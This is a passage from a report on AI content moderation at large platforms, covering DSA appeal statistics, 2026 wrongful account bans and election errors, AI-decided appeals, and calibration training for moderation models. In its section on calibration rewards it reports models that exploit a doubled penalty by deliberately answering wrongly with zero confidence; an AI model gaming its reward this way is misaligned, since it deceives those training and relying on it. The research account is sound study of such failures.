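| Appeals Centre Europe | Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Appeals Centre also made 7,378 default rulings, in which the user won because the platform had not sent the content. Counting these as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* gives a rate of 85.5% for all outside bodies, but that figure probably includes default rulings. A default ruling shows that the platform failed to cooperate, but not whether its first decision was right.

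Even when defaults are excluded, the rates differ between bodies. User Rights rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed in substance. It may have received stronger cases than the Appeals Centre, or it may have judged similar cases differently.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Appeal outcomes alone can't establish how often a platform's first decisions are wrong, because they don't include the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. Suppose users appeal 5% of decisions and the platform reverses 30% of those. If it decides every appeal correctly, 1.5% of all its decisions are known to be wrong, and the overall error rate is *qv* + (1 − *q*)*e*, where *q* is the share of decisions that users appeal, *v* is the overturn rate and *e* is the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. The overall rate is 1.5% if *e* is zero and 6.25% if *e*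 is 5%. If people with good cases are just as likely to appeal as everyone else, *e* is 30%, and so is the overall rate.

The overturn rate also depends on who appeals. In the table below, a platform has punished 100,000 users, 10,000 of them wrongly, and its reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| Who appeals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the wrongly punished, 5% of the rest | 4,700 | 200 | 4% |
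| 5% of everyone | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| 20% of the wrongly punished, 5% of the rest | 6,500 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 20% of the wrongly punished, 1% of the rest | 2,900 | 2,000 | 69% |

The first decisions are equally good in every row. A platform could lower its overturn rate by making appeals so discouraging that only persistent rule-breakers file them, or raise it by persuading people with hopeless cases not to appeal.

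*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that TikTok took 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025. TikTok decided 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 6% of those actions, and reversed about 7.1 million decisions. On these figures, about 2.8% of its actions were known mistakes. But TikTok entered only 169.2 million such actions in the EU's public database, which should match its transparency report. With that total, the share would be 4.2%. Neither percentage is exact, because some complaints were presumably about posts TikTok had left up.

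YouTube's overturn rate is about a fifth of TikTok's. Its first decisions may be better, its reviewers may be less willing to admit mistakes, or its users may file more appeals that have no merit. YouTube seems to favour the last explanation, because it issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in those six months, whereas all the very large platforms together issued only 438 for unfounded notices. Either YouTube receives a very large number of unfounded appeals, or it is too quick to treat a rejected appeal as abuse and may be suspending people whose appeals were justified.

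The Appeals Centre's cases are also far from a random sample. Campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes it reviewed about posts left up, and it overturned 68% of those decisions. The groups had reason to choose clear violations. One organisation submitted racist comments about Black footballers after a Champions League match, and the Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 of these cases it had reviewed. The overturn rate for posts left up was 63%, and would be roughly 58% without the three main groups' disputes, so their choices explain only part of the high rate. Individual users also choose which decisions to dispute.

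For account suspensions, the platform affects which disputes can be reviewed on the evidence. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent the relevant content in fewer than 100. If Meta found it easier to send content that strongly supported the suspension, the 35% overturn rate is lower than it would be across all eligible disputes. The Centre also doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts, impersonation, copyright or child sexual abuse material. People complain most bitterly of wrongful bans in several of these situations, and the 35% rate is a poor guide to how often those bans are wrong.

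Appeal figures leave out decisions that users don't contest. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture. After two users reported it, a human reviewer found a violation and Meta disabled the account. The owner never appealed, but Meta referred the case to the Board because it found such accounts hard to judge. The lack of an appeal therefore didn't mean the decision was easy, and it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

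A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. If Jonas explains on appeal that he and Mira were planning a bike ride, the reviewer knows something that the first adjudicator didn't. Reviewers also make mistakes, and some reversals restore posts that did break a rule.

### The platforms' own error rates

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains in its guide to the reports. In principle, publishing these rates would fill the gap that appeals leave, because a platform can check decisions that nobody has challenged. These are some of the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025.

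| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Violations are so rare that Facebook can report 100% accuracy while missing almost half of them. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a system with Facebook's precision and recall is right about 99.95% of the time, which rounds to 100%. YouTube's recall would mean that its software caught about one violation in 670, so YouTube presumably measured something different from the other platforms.

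The precision figures are hard to reconcile with the number of decisions reversed on appeal. TikTok's precision of 97.6% implies that 2.4% of its automated findings are wrong. If that rate held for all 258.7 million of its actions, TikTok would have made about 6.2 million mistakes, yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal alone. The difference might be explained by complaints about posts left up, or by reversals that only reduced a penalty. Otherwise, either the precision figure is too high or TikTok restores many posts that it still thinks broke a rule.

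Meta claimed a lower figure for its worldwide moderation in the third quarter of 2025, as described earlier, than the 96% and 97% in its EU reports. The worldwide and EU figures may both be right, because the EU ones cover only automated moderation, but a user who has lost an account can't tell which applies.

None of this evidence distinguishes language models from older classifiers, or even clearly separates decisions made by software from those made by people. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their EU reports but marked no decisions in the public database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its database entries as involving no automation, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave error rates for all 24 official EU languages, as the template requires. TikTok, Snapchat and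 YouTube reported by country instead, which would hide poor results for a minority language.

### When AI decides the appeal

If a platform sends an appeal to the model that made the first decision, using the same prompt and case information, the model will probably repeat its verdict even if it was wrong. Adding the user's objection to the prompt may lead the model to reverse the verdict, whether or not the objection is sound.

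Suppose 1,000 users appeal, and the first decision was wrong in 300 cases. A perfect reviewer would reverse those 300. The same model, rerun at zero temperature with no new information, would reverse almost none. A model that reversed itself as often as those in the experiments on flat contradiction described earlier would overturn 279 of the wrong decisions and 530 of the right ones. The overturn rates would be 30%, about 0% and 81%, although the first decisions were the same each time. A very low rate could therefore mean that the first decisions were excellent or that the appeals only reran the same model on the same information.

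A different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If a second model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first model's, it will correct 270 of the 300 mistakes. If it repeats 80% of them, it will correct 60. Two models from the same company, trained on the same past decisions, are likely to be closer to the second case. Giving the model the thread, the account's login history or the user's explanation may help more than changing the model.

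The Oversight Board made a similar criticism in its June 2026 decision on the account that had threatened a journalist, writing that an appeal against a ban is ineffective if the platform reruns the same automated process "expecting different results with the same inputs". It wanted platforms to let users explain themselves in writing, perhaps with tags such as "it's satire", and to use AI to take those explanations into account. It also wanted platforms to prioritize unclear cases for human review, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban.

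The Board upheld the ban in that case. The criticism of automated appeals came largely from more than 750 public comments, many from people who had lost accounts and didn't know why. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These commenters chose to write in, and the Board called their experiences anecdotal. It made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. McConnell, a Board member, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that platforms should tell users whether and how AI was used. Without that information, a user whose appeal is rejected in two minutes can't tell how the decision was made.

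### The account bans of 2026

The case of Jasmine Ault of Toronto shows how much guessing an appeal can involve. As SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts from Canadian news reports, Meta shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September. She appealed, and within minutes Meta told her that the case was closed and she could not appeal again. She could reach only AI chatbots, which couldn't help, and she never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken.

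TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'* says Meta's AI closed the case. The case was closed so quickly that software probably did it, but that software could have been a language model, an older classifier or a simple rule that certain bans are final. There is also no independent check on whether Ault had broken a rule, because Meta did not discuss the case with reporters.

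In July, the New York Times reported on several users with complaints about Meta's moderation. One was Camille Hanson, who taught English with her husband through accounts with nearly a million followers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, says Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March, accusing Hanson of fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

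Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is true, these cases are not evidence that language models make bad first decisions. According to 凤凰网科技's summary of the Times article, the older tools were also AI, so a headline blaming "AI" could be accurate but mislead readers about which kind. Hanson's ban came in the same month Meta announced its new systems, which is consistent with Meta's explanation.

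But the reply covered only who imposed the bans. It didn't address whether a person or a model rejected Hanson's appeal, which matters at least as much. Constantin writes that Meta planned in March to give AI more power over both bans and appeals, while Meta's announcement promised that people would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. Both can be true if a model prepares the decision and a person approves it, or if people see only some of the appeals. Meta could clear this up by publishing how many account appeals a person reads before the company rejects them, and how often that person disagrees with the model.

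A newspaper selected these five cases, so they can't show how common wrongful bans are either, but they do illustrate what can go wrong after one. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again within days over copyright, and then restored it again. Reversing a ban protects the user only if the system that issues the next penalty takes the reversal into account.

### Errors during the elections

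Several restrictions on political accounts in autumn 2026 became part of the same argument about AI, but few clearly involved a decision on a harm report. In Brazil, Meta briefly stopped President Lula's campaign page from running political ads in September. Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that Meta told the campaign only that some of its activities broke the rules. Lula's party appealed, and Meta lifted the restriction. On the same day, Meta had also taken down an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video critical of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta later restored the profile.

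Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Lula's campaign then went to Brazil's electoral court, which ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied any bias. Among other measures, it promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours. The electoral prosecutor's office doubted the explanation because the errors had varied by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign said it had been treated unfairly too. One of the disputed errors came from Meta's translation software, not its moderation. The software had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president.

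The No Kings suspension in the United States is even weaker evidence about language models. Instagram took down the protest coalition's account for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action, and the administrators couldn't get back in for several hours. Meta first cited unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its network security systems had detected a tool based on Anthropic's Claude reading profiles and posts in intense bursts. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) likewise reports that this activity set off the security system. According to Meta, then, the software reacted to a pattern of traffic and did not judge what No Kings had posted.

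The Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on the election cases three days later. According to Prokerala's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026), the Board said that Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error and that specialists should have reviewed the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts. It also asked why the accounts weren't in Cross-Check, a Meta programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review before a penalty takes effect.

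That is a reasonable question during an election, when a one-day ban can do damage that no later reversal will undo. But the cases also show how much redress depends on prominence. A presidential campaign could go to court and No Kings could make national news within hours, but few users can do either. If platforms give quick human review only to people who can embarrass them, they will mostly notice and correct the errors that affect those people.

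### What appeals could teach a model

Every appeal that a careful reviewer decides produces a labelled example, often a difficult one. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use rulings from outside bodies to clarify policies they apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of automated systems and retrain moderators. Platforms could use the Appeals Centre's results to decide where to look first. It overturned 80% of decisions to leave up suspected scams, although it had reviewed only 45, and 70% of more than 1,400 decisions to leave up reported hate speech, compared with 31% for misinformation. A platform might lower its threshold for removing hate speech, but it would need to check a random sample of reports first, because campaigners had selected many of the hate speech cases.

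Training directly on successful appeals is riskier. If a platform adds 10,000 reversed removals to the training data, every new example teaches the model to leave a post up, and the model may then miss more real threats. The platform should also include the appeals it rejected and the successful appeals by people in Mira's position, whose reports it had wrongly dismissed. It should leave out default rulings. Otherwise, the Appeals Centre's 7,378 defaults would outnumber its reviewed decisions by more than two to one and teach the model that almost every first decision was wrong.

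The reason for a reversal matters as much as the outcome. If reviewers keep restoring comments after reading the thread, the platform should give the model the thread. If they restore posts because the policy is ambiguous, the platform should rewrite it. Retraining makes sense mainly when the model had everything it needed and still got the case wrong. A platform that records only "upheld" or "reversed" can't tell these situations apart.

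A reversal can also help people who never appealed. Suppose the model punishes all 1,000 cyclists in the earlier example and 5% of them appeal. Reversing those 50 decisions leaves 950 people with strikes they don't deserve. The platform could also search for similar comments and reopen those cases. It would need to check them in groups, because the same words might be a real threat in a few cases.

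To learn its true error rate, a platform also has to check decisions that nobody appealed. It could have people recheck 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If 40 turned out to be wrong, the error rate among unappealed decisions would be about 4%, give or take 1.2 percentage points. In the earlier example, where 1.5% of all decisions were known mistakes, the overall error rate would then be about 5.3%. The platform could make separate estimates for language models, older classifiers and human reviewers, and for each major language.

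As models decide more appeals, Meta will have fewer new human decisions of the kind it has used for training. If Meta then trained the models on their own rulings, and a model had wrongly punished Jonas and wrongly rejected his appeal, the training data would label that mistake as correct. To prevent this, people would need to keep deciding a random share of appeals without seeing the model's verdict first.

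## Does a model's confidence predict its errors, and can training improve it?

Appeals and random checks find mistakes after the platform has acted. If a model's confidence were reliable, the platform could pick out doubtful verdicts before it hid Jonas's comment or dismissed Mira's report. The confidence scores of models that moderate content are usually too high, but they still help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Training can make confidence match accuracy more closely, although most of the evidence comes from quiz questions and mathematics, not from harm reports.

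### Four ways to read confidence

A platform can estimate a language model's confidence from token probabilities, the scores the model gives to its possible answers. TikTok does this with "yes" and "no". Getting these scores along with the verdict takes almost no extra computation, but some companies hide them from their customers.

Another option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, say from 1 to 10. This works with any model, but the scale is coarse, and the number is just more generated text.

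Another option is to run the model several times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight out of ten runs classify Jonas's comment as a threat, the confidence is 80%. This has the same drawbacks as the majority voting described earlier.

Finally, engineers can train a separate program to predict the model's errors from past verdicts that people have checked. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines several of the signals above.

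### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Here are 1,000 invented verdicts, grouped by confidence.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the verdicts. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15 = 10.5 points, or 0.105. The model is overconfident, and the verdicts it was surest about account for 7.5 of the 10.5 points.

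For confidence to be useful, a platform needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones, as well as a low ECE. This model was right 73% of the time overall, so if it had given 73% confidence for every verdict, its ECE would have been zero, but nobody could have used the number to find the errors.

Hu's test of about 1,400 safety items, described earlier, measured both properties. All six general models were overconfident. Their ECE ranged from 0.13 to 0.37 with token probabilities and from 0.04 to 0.19 with stated numbers. For every model, the stated numbers were better calibrated, but token probabilities were better at picking out errors. Agreement across five runs was a weaker guide.

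Hu then set aside the least confident half of each model's verdicts. Among the rest, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma 2 9B and from 14% to 4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest ECEs, but its error rate fell the least, from 32% to 25%.

An average can also hide which people a model's overconfidence affects. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. Its confidence would have been a fair guide if Jonas had made a threat, but close to worthless if he had not.

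Engineers can correct much of this without retraining the model. In the simplest method, temperature scaling, they divide the model's scores by the temperature that best fits a set of checked verdicts. If "yes" scores 4 and "no" scores 0, the confidence is 98%. Dividing the scores by four lowers it to 73%. Hu found that the best divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE to between about a third and a sixth of its original level. But the division doesn't change any verdict or the order of the items by confidence, so a model that gives its mistakes higher confidence than its correct verdicts will still do so.

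### A cheap model and 142,658 comments

Karan Yadav, a researcher at Google, ran a much larger test in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*. The test used comments from the Civil Comments dataset, which records what share of human raters called each comment toxic. Of the 142,658 comments tested, about 25,000 were a random sample, and Yadav chose most of the rest so that disputed cases would be more common than in ordinary traffic.

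Yadav mainly studied an unnamed commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. It costs $0.000025 a comment, and the whole study cost $3.80. For each comment, Yadav asked the model one question about toxicity in general, six about particular kinds, such as threats and insults, and three about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

The model ranked comments fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for a list of toxic words and 0.91 for a simple program trained on the dataset's own labels. Its probabilities were much worse than its ranking. In the random sample, when the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. The ECE was 0.33. Yadav then used labelled comments to convert each probability into the share of raters who usually called such comments toxic. This reduced the ECE to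 0.13, which is still large.

These figures are based on reading the model's probability as a forecast of the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, but it could also be a forecast of the majority verdict. If 60% of the public would call a comment toxic, the correct forecast is 60% for one person's verdict but about 98% for the majority verdict of 101 people. This difference in definition may explain some of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of it, since comments that average 49% almost certainly include many that most raters thought harmless.

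Yadav also compared the cheap model with 14 leading ones, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but on only 56 comments. The leading models' AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.905, against 0.83 for the cheap model, and their ECEs from about 0.05 to 0.19, against 0.155. Only one of the 14 had an AUROC higher than the cheap model's by more than chance could explain, but a test this small could easily miss real differences between the cheap model and the other 13. The ECEs are also rough, because 56 comments split into ten confidence groups would average fewer than six per group, and even a perfectly calibrated model would show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance.

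Guard models did poorly in Yadav's test on 435 comments, where five of them had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.83 and the worst had an ECE of 0.43. Hu instead found that, outside the data they had trained on, guard models were better calibrated than general models, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.21. Three of the guard models were in both studies, so the difference probably comes from the tests. Hu's datasets labelled items as either harmful or harmless, and the sample from one of them left out borderline cases, which Yadav deliberately included. A guard model's confidence may be reasonable for a clear violation but misleading for a comment that some people find rude.

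### Two kinds of doubt

Yadav's main finding is that a platform asking how sure a model is may mean one of two different things: whether people would disagree about the comment, or whether acting on the verdict risks a serious mistake.

Suppose a platform considers missed abuse five times as bad as a wrongful removal. If half of all raters call a comment toxic, disagreement is at its highest, but the platform should clearly remove the comment. The decision is hardest when only one rater in six calls a comment toxic. Most raters then agree that the comment is harmless, but leaving it up and removing it have the same expected harm (5 × 1/6 = 1 × 5/6).

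The best signal depended on what Yadav was trying to find. For the quarter of comments that raters disputed most, the model's confidence in its main answer had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, while its average doubt across the six narrower questions scored 0.75. For verdicts that were harmful to act on, confidence in the main answer worked best, and the six questions were barely better than a random choice.

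That last success was partly luck. The model was so overconfident that when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic. That 24% happened to be near the point where the decision was closest under the costs Yadav had chosen. The same signal might fail with other costs or after recalibration.

The six questions also failed on a collection of hate speech from another platform, with an AUROC of 0.52 for finding disputed comments. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) instead gave five copies of GPT-5.4 Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law, and tested them on 1,000 comments from the same collection. These are the AUROCs for finding the quarter of comments that raters disputed most.

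| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Agreement across ten runs of one prompt | 0.64 |
| Split in the votes of the five copies | 0.66 |
| Split in the votes, plus similarity of their reasons | 0.72 |

The last signal gives special weight to cases where the copies offered similar reasons but reached different verdicts. It beats the other signals by a modest margin, and Wawer and Chudziak did not measure how much the scores would vary between runs. Still, both studies suggest that asking about a comment from several angles exposes more disagreement than repeating the same question. Yadav's model gave almost identical probabilities when it judged the same comment five times.

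### Reasoning can inflate confidence

In moderation tests by Bachar and colleagues, asking a model to think step by step inflated its confidence and harmed its calibration.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, explains why the probability of a model's verdict is usually close to 0 or 100%. By the time the model gives its verdict, it has usually reached a conclusion in its written reasoning, and the verdict only repeats it. The probability therefore shows how firmly the verdict follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

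Averaging the model's probabilities over several runs can recover some of the uncertainty lost in a single run. If the model concludes in seven of ten runs that Jonas made a threat, and in the other three that he didn't, with 99% confidence each time, the average probability of a threat is about 70%. Liu and colleagues measured the share of violations they could catch while keeping precision at 90%. On one of Meta's tasks, averaging four runs raised that share by five percentage points, and further runs added nothing.

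A change to the prompt helped far more on another task. The model gave a first verdict, answered narrower questions about the evidence, and then gave a final verdict, which raised the share of violations caught at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. This measures how well the scores separate violations from harmless posts, so it doesn't prove that 80% of the posts now scored at 80% are violations.

Other results suggest that reasoning can improve calibration. Hu found an ECE of 0.11 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary version. However, the ordinary version flagged nearly everything, so it had a lot of room to improve, and the extra training may have helped in ways unrelated to reasoning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model with ordinary training answer a question and then write about how its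 answer might be wrong, which lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Reasoning about possible mistakes may improve calibration even when reasoning towards a verdict harms it.

### Why models learn to guess confidently

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so nothing in this training discourages confident errors, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out.

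Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, in this way on 20,000 quiz questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question required facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. The trained model answered 63% of test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37. This ECE matches the model's 37% error rate, which suggests that it claimed near-certainty for almost every answer.

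Their remedy was to subtract a penalty, the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*, so the model minimizes its average penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 points for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

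With the penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore kept the point for a right answer. An honest model then earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. Because this increases with *p*, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

The next table compares the two rewards. Each cell shows accuracy, then ECE.

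| Training questions | Test questions | Right answers only | With the confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

On familiar questions, the penalty brought the model's stated confidence much closer to how often it was right, with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of the gain on HotpotQA came from having the model write about possible mistakes. Without that step, the expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.09. On unfamiliar questions, the penalty roughly halved the calibration error, but the remaining gap, 21 to 25 points on average, is still too large to take the stated confidence at face value.

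A separate error predictor did nearly as well on familiar questions, with ECEs of 0.07 and 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was 0.24 after training on HotpotQA and 0.33 after training on mathematics. In mathematics, it told right answers from wrong ones better than the retrained model did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A platform that can't retrain its model, perhaps because it rents one from another company, would therefore lose less than the main result suggests.

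In later work, *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence that a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines how rewards for calibration can go wrong.

Doubling the penalty changes an honest model's average reward to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%. The model can then do better on a hard question by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, for a reward of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model with the doubled penalty, its accuracy on the hardest HotpotQA questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% when they rewarded only right answers. On the easy ones, it was 53.0%, compared with 62.7%. With the penalty alone, accuracy was close to zero. Models sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

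A model should have less incentive to use this trick in a yes-or-no moderation task. If it can identify "no violation" as the wrong verdict, it can also identify "violation" as the right one, which scores higher. The risk returns when the model must choose among 20 policies, or when the prompt lets it answer "cannot tell".

### Training a model to abstain

A developer can also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring rule by Kalai and colleagues that gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. On average, answering then scores higher than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. If *t* is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain. With a 95% chance, it would gain half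 a point on average.

Tan and colleagues proved that averaging this rule over many values of *t* produces rewards for honest confidence. The reward that Damani and colleagues used is one of them, and it gives low values of *t* more weight than high ones. A platform can therefore train a model to state its confidence honestly and choose afterwards the confidence below which the model abstains. It could demand more certainty for a ban than for a warning label without training another model.

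Most of these rewards had little effect on accuracy. On the hardest questions in one mathematics set, a model trained with them answered between 31% and 33% correctly, compared with 32% when it was rewarded only for right answers. On another set, one of the rewards cut accuracy on the easiest questions from 53% to 33%. The models were small, and every question had a definite answer.

### Learning from divided raters

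Harm reports often have no definite answer, but the same algebra still applies. If the reward compares the model's forecast with the verdict of one randomly chosen rater, the average penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the share of raters who would call the post a violation. The model can then learn that three in five people would call a comment offensive, rather than learning only that it is offensive.

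Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models on how raters split in their judgments. In one dataset, five people had judged whether each online post was offensive. The researchers measured the average gap between the model's forecast and the actual split. If a model gave a post a 90% chance of being offensive and 60% of raters called it offensive, the gap was 0.30.

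Training reduced Qwen 3 8B's average gap on offensive posts from 0.269 to 0.160. Ordinary training on majority verdicts was enough to reduce it to 0.196, so about a third of the improvement came from the rater splits and the more elaborate method. Accuracy rose from 67% to 84%, also mostly because of ordinary training.

Retraining may not be necessary. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram, each graded by five raters as mild, moderate or severe. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers trained a small text classifier, not a large language model, and measured the squared difference between its forecasts and the share of raters who chose each grade.

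| Step | Squared gap | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority grades | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Recalibrated on rater splits | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on rater splits, then recalibrated | 0.137 | 70% |
| Best possible with five raters | 0.069 | 100% |

Half the possible improvement came from temperature scaling, which made an overconfident classifier less confident without using any information about how the raters had split. Temperature scaling also helped on two other datasets, where it achieved 63% and 27% of the possible improvement, but recalibrating on the splits added nothing on those datasets.

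Recalibration is attractive partly because data on how raters split on each item is expensive to collect. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) says that training on such data takes thousands of items with repeated human labels, which most projects lack. Bisharat and colleagues recalibrated with one rater's grade per comment and got almost the same result as with all five raters' grades. Moderation queues already produce single verdicts like these.

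Better forecasts of how raters will split don't resolve their disagreements. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that training on rater splits barely changed a model's score on posts at the border between hateful and merely offensive (0.605 against 0.595, a difference that chance could explain). A model that treated each rater separately was better calibrated but did worst on disputed posts. On one dataset, about irony, Bisharat and colleagues found that forecasting the split brought the model closer to the judgements of both men and women. It still fitted one group better than the other by the same margin, because it gave a single forecast for each comment.

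### Do the gains last?

The evidence for rewarding honest confidence comes mostly from quiz questions and mathematics. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used only these. Lu and colleagues used offensive posts, but the posts came from a research dataset and lacked the reporters, threads and account histories that a platform would have.

Liu and colleagues used real moderation cases from three of Meta's tasks. When they rewarded little besides correct verdicts, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, so they added rewards for the length and quality of the reasoning. On one task, this raised the F1 of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.49 to 0.61. But they did not reward well-calibrated confidence. Adding the squared-error penalty to that experiment and measuring ECE before and after would fill the biggest gap in this research.

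The gains usually shrink on new topics, as they did on Damani and colleagues' unfamiliar questions. In the study by Lu and colleagues, a model trained on sarcasm had an average gap of 0.228 on offensive posts, down from 0.269 without training, but training on offensive posts reduced the gap to 0.160. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that a calibration reward gives the model the right incentive but doesn't guarantee good calibration, and that developers must check the result on fresh data.

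A new policy could cause a similar problem, though none of these training experiments changed the rules between training and testing. A confidence correction fitted under one harassment policy reflects how often the model was right under that policy. If the platform then bans a new kind of insult, the model may be just as confident but wrong more often. The platform should recheck calibration after each policy change, using verdicts that people have reviewed under the new policy.

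Each dialect also needs its own calibration check. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for every verdict, and is correct on 82% of posts in standard English and 62% of posts in a minority dialect. If the dialect accounts for a tenth of all posts, the model is correct 80% of the time overall. Its ECE is zero, but it is overconfident by 18 points on posts in the dialect. Hu's benchmark does not break down results by dialect, and the training studies did not test for this problem.

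Biased labels are harder to detect. Rewarding a model for honest confidence trains it to predict the labels. If reviewers regularly mistake a friendly phrase for a threat, a well-trained model will be highly confident that the phrase is a threat, and its confidence will look justified in every test against those reviewers' labels.

These experiments also did not test whether a model's confidence stays reliable when someone tries to manipulate it. The letter swap in Hu's test, described earlier, must have changed some models' confidence along with their verdicts, because the token probabilities came from those same letters. A persuasive appeal might do the same. If it made the model wrong but highly confident, a platform that sent only low-confidence cases to people would miss the error. Researchers could test this by adding the kinds of appeal described earlier to cases with known answers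 and measuring how much the stated confidence changed.

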